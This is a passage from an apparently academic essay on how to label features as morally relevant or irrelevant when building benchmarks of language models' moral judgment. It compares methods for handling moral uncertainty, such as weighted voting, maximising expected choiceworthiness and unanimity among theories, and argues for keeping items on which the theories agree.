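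These percentages also depend on which theories are listed, even when the feature stays the same. If the feature matters on four of five theories, a cutoff of 0.5 labels it relevant in 94% of random credence assignments. None of these percentages is the probability that a label is correct, because a rule can give the same wrong label across most assignments.

### Telling good models from bad ones

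*MoReBench* tested its criteria on reasoning of known quality. Six experts wrote weak, middling and strong reasoning about 30 dilemmas, and the scores for the three levels differed significantly. Five other experts wrote strong reasoning for the opposite conclusions, which scored about the same as the first group's strong reasoning (0.55 compared with 0.53). Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small bias, but the procedure is worth copying.

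If the promise item were labeled "relevant", a consequentialist would fail it however carefully they reasoned, while a careless person who likes keeping promises would pass. The item would separate people more by their moral theory than by how well they judge.

Asking models for reasons instead of verdicts may not distinguish them much better. When Zhu and Lazar had models write their own criteria, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2% of the content of the human criteria, about as much as the leading models did. A test that checked only whether a model could name the relevant considerations would barely separate them. A test that also penalized irrelevant considerations might separate them better.

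The next table shows how well each method meets the five standards. The last row is for a test that keeps only the features that every theory agrees on.

| Method | Pass condition | Reproducible | Stable | Distinguishes good judgment | Covers contested features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My favorite theory | Definite | Good, since only one theory's experts matter | Poor when credences are close | Only by that theory's standard | Yes |
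| Weighted vote | Definite | Fair | Fair, but dividing an option can change the label | Doubtful | Yes |
| MEC with a fixed exchange rate | Definite | Poor unless test-makers share the scores | Good for credences, poor for scale | Doubtful | Yes |
| MEC with rescaling in each item | Definite | Fair if the options are fixed | Poor, since an added option can change the label | Doubtful | Yes |
| Moral parliament | Definite after the vote | Poor without detailed rules | Poor, since vote trading links the items | Doubtful | Yes |
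| Unanimity | Definite | Good | Good for a fixed list of theories | Good if the cases are hard | No |

### When the weights make a difference

The larger problem is that credences matter least for the most secure labels. Suppose the test-maker uses the same credences for both versions of an item. If a feature doesn't change the verdict under any theory, the credence that it matters is 0, whatever the weights are, and both My Favorite Theory and the weighted vote label it "irrelevant". The test-maker could have assigned that label from the theories' verdicts alone, without using credences.

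When the theories disagree, the label depends on the method as well as the credences, as the promise and distance items showed. People who agree on every credence can therefore still reject the label.

The methods tend to agree when one theory has most of the credence and the choice matters no more under the others. But the label is then the same as that theory's verdict, so the test-maker could have asked the theory's defenders directly.

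MEC provides some exceptions, because it can label a feature "relevant" when the feature changes no theory's verdict, as in Susan's case. It can also label a feature "irrelevant" when the feature changes every theory's verdict. Suppose two theories are equally probable. On one, option A is better by 10 points in the base version and option B is better by 1 point in the variant. On the other, B is better by 1 point in the base version and A is better by 10 points in the variant. MEC picks A in both versions, so it labels the feature "irrelevant". Credences that vary with the situation, as Szabo and Modgil propose, would create more exceptions.

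In these cases, weighting produces a label that we could not get by applying each theory separately. But the label is useful only if MEC is the right account of how an uncertain person should behave.

### What weighting is good for

Defenders of weighting can reply that test-makers who avoid credences make the same choices without writing them down. In the earlier example, Marcus is considering a facial-recognition job that another candidate would take if he refused. An expert who marks the other candidate as irrelevant has in effect given consequentialism little weight. If the expert had to publish credences and scores, critics could change any number they disagreed with and see whether the label changed. Xu and Jurgens similarly argue that combining annotators' answers into one label is a normative choice as well as a technical one.

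Test-makers can also use weighting to decide which items to drop. They could calculate each item's label under several methods, with a range of credences and exchange rates, and keep only the items whose labels never change. The promise item would fail this check because My Favorite Theory gives it a different label than the other methods do.

This is a good reply, but it makes credences useful mainly for selecting items. The selected items will mostly be ones on which the theories agree or one theory dominates, and weighting was supposed to let us test the others.

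### Keeping only what the theories agree on

A simpler approach is to keep an item only if every theory on the list implies the same label for it. The test-maker then needs no credences, exchange rates or delegates. The test can also include items that vary a feature relevant under all the theories, such as whether a syringe contains medicine or poison, to catch models that pass the other items by never changing their verdicts.

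Under strict unanimity, disagreement from any one theory excludes an item, however implausible that theory is. If the list included a single racist view, the test-maker would have to drop items about skin color, which a test of moral judgment should certainly cover.

An abstention band handles this more gradually. With a band from 0.05 to 0.95, a credence of 0.001 in the racist view would leave skin color in the test with the label "irrelevant", as would any other credence below 0.05. Here weighting improves on unanimity, and nobody has to defend choosing a credence of 0.40 over 0.45.

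An uncontroversial feature can appear in a very hard case, so the remaining items need not be easy. For example, the color of the office walls is uncontroversially irrelevant to the contested question of whether Marcus should take the job. Paraphrasing, which is irrelevant under every moral theory, produced large changes in Libert and colleagues' study, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changed verdicts were concentrated in ambiguous cases. A test made of uncontroversial features in difficult dilemmas could therefore distinguish models well.

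Such a test could still include contested features as unscored items, with each theory's label next to the model's verdicts. In the appointment example, the tester would report how often the model changed its answer and which theories that pattern fits. A developer could then learn that a model ignores promises whenever the consequences are equal, and decide what to do about it without first accepting anyone's credences.
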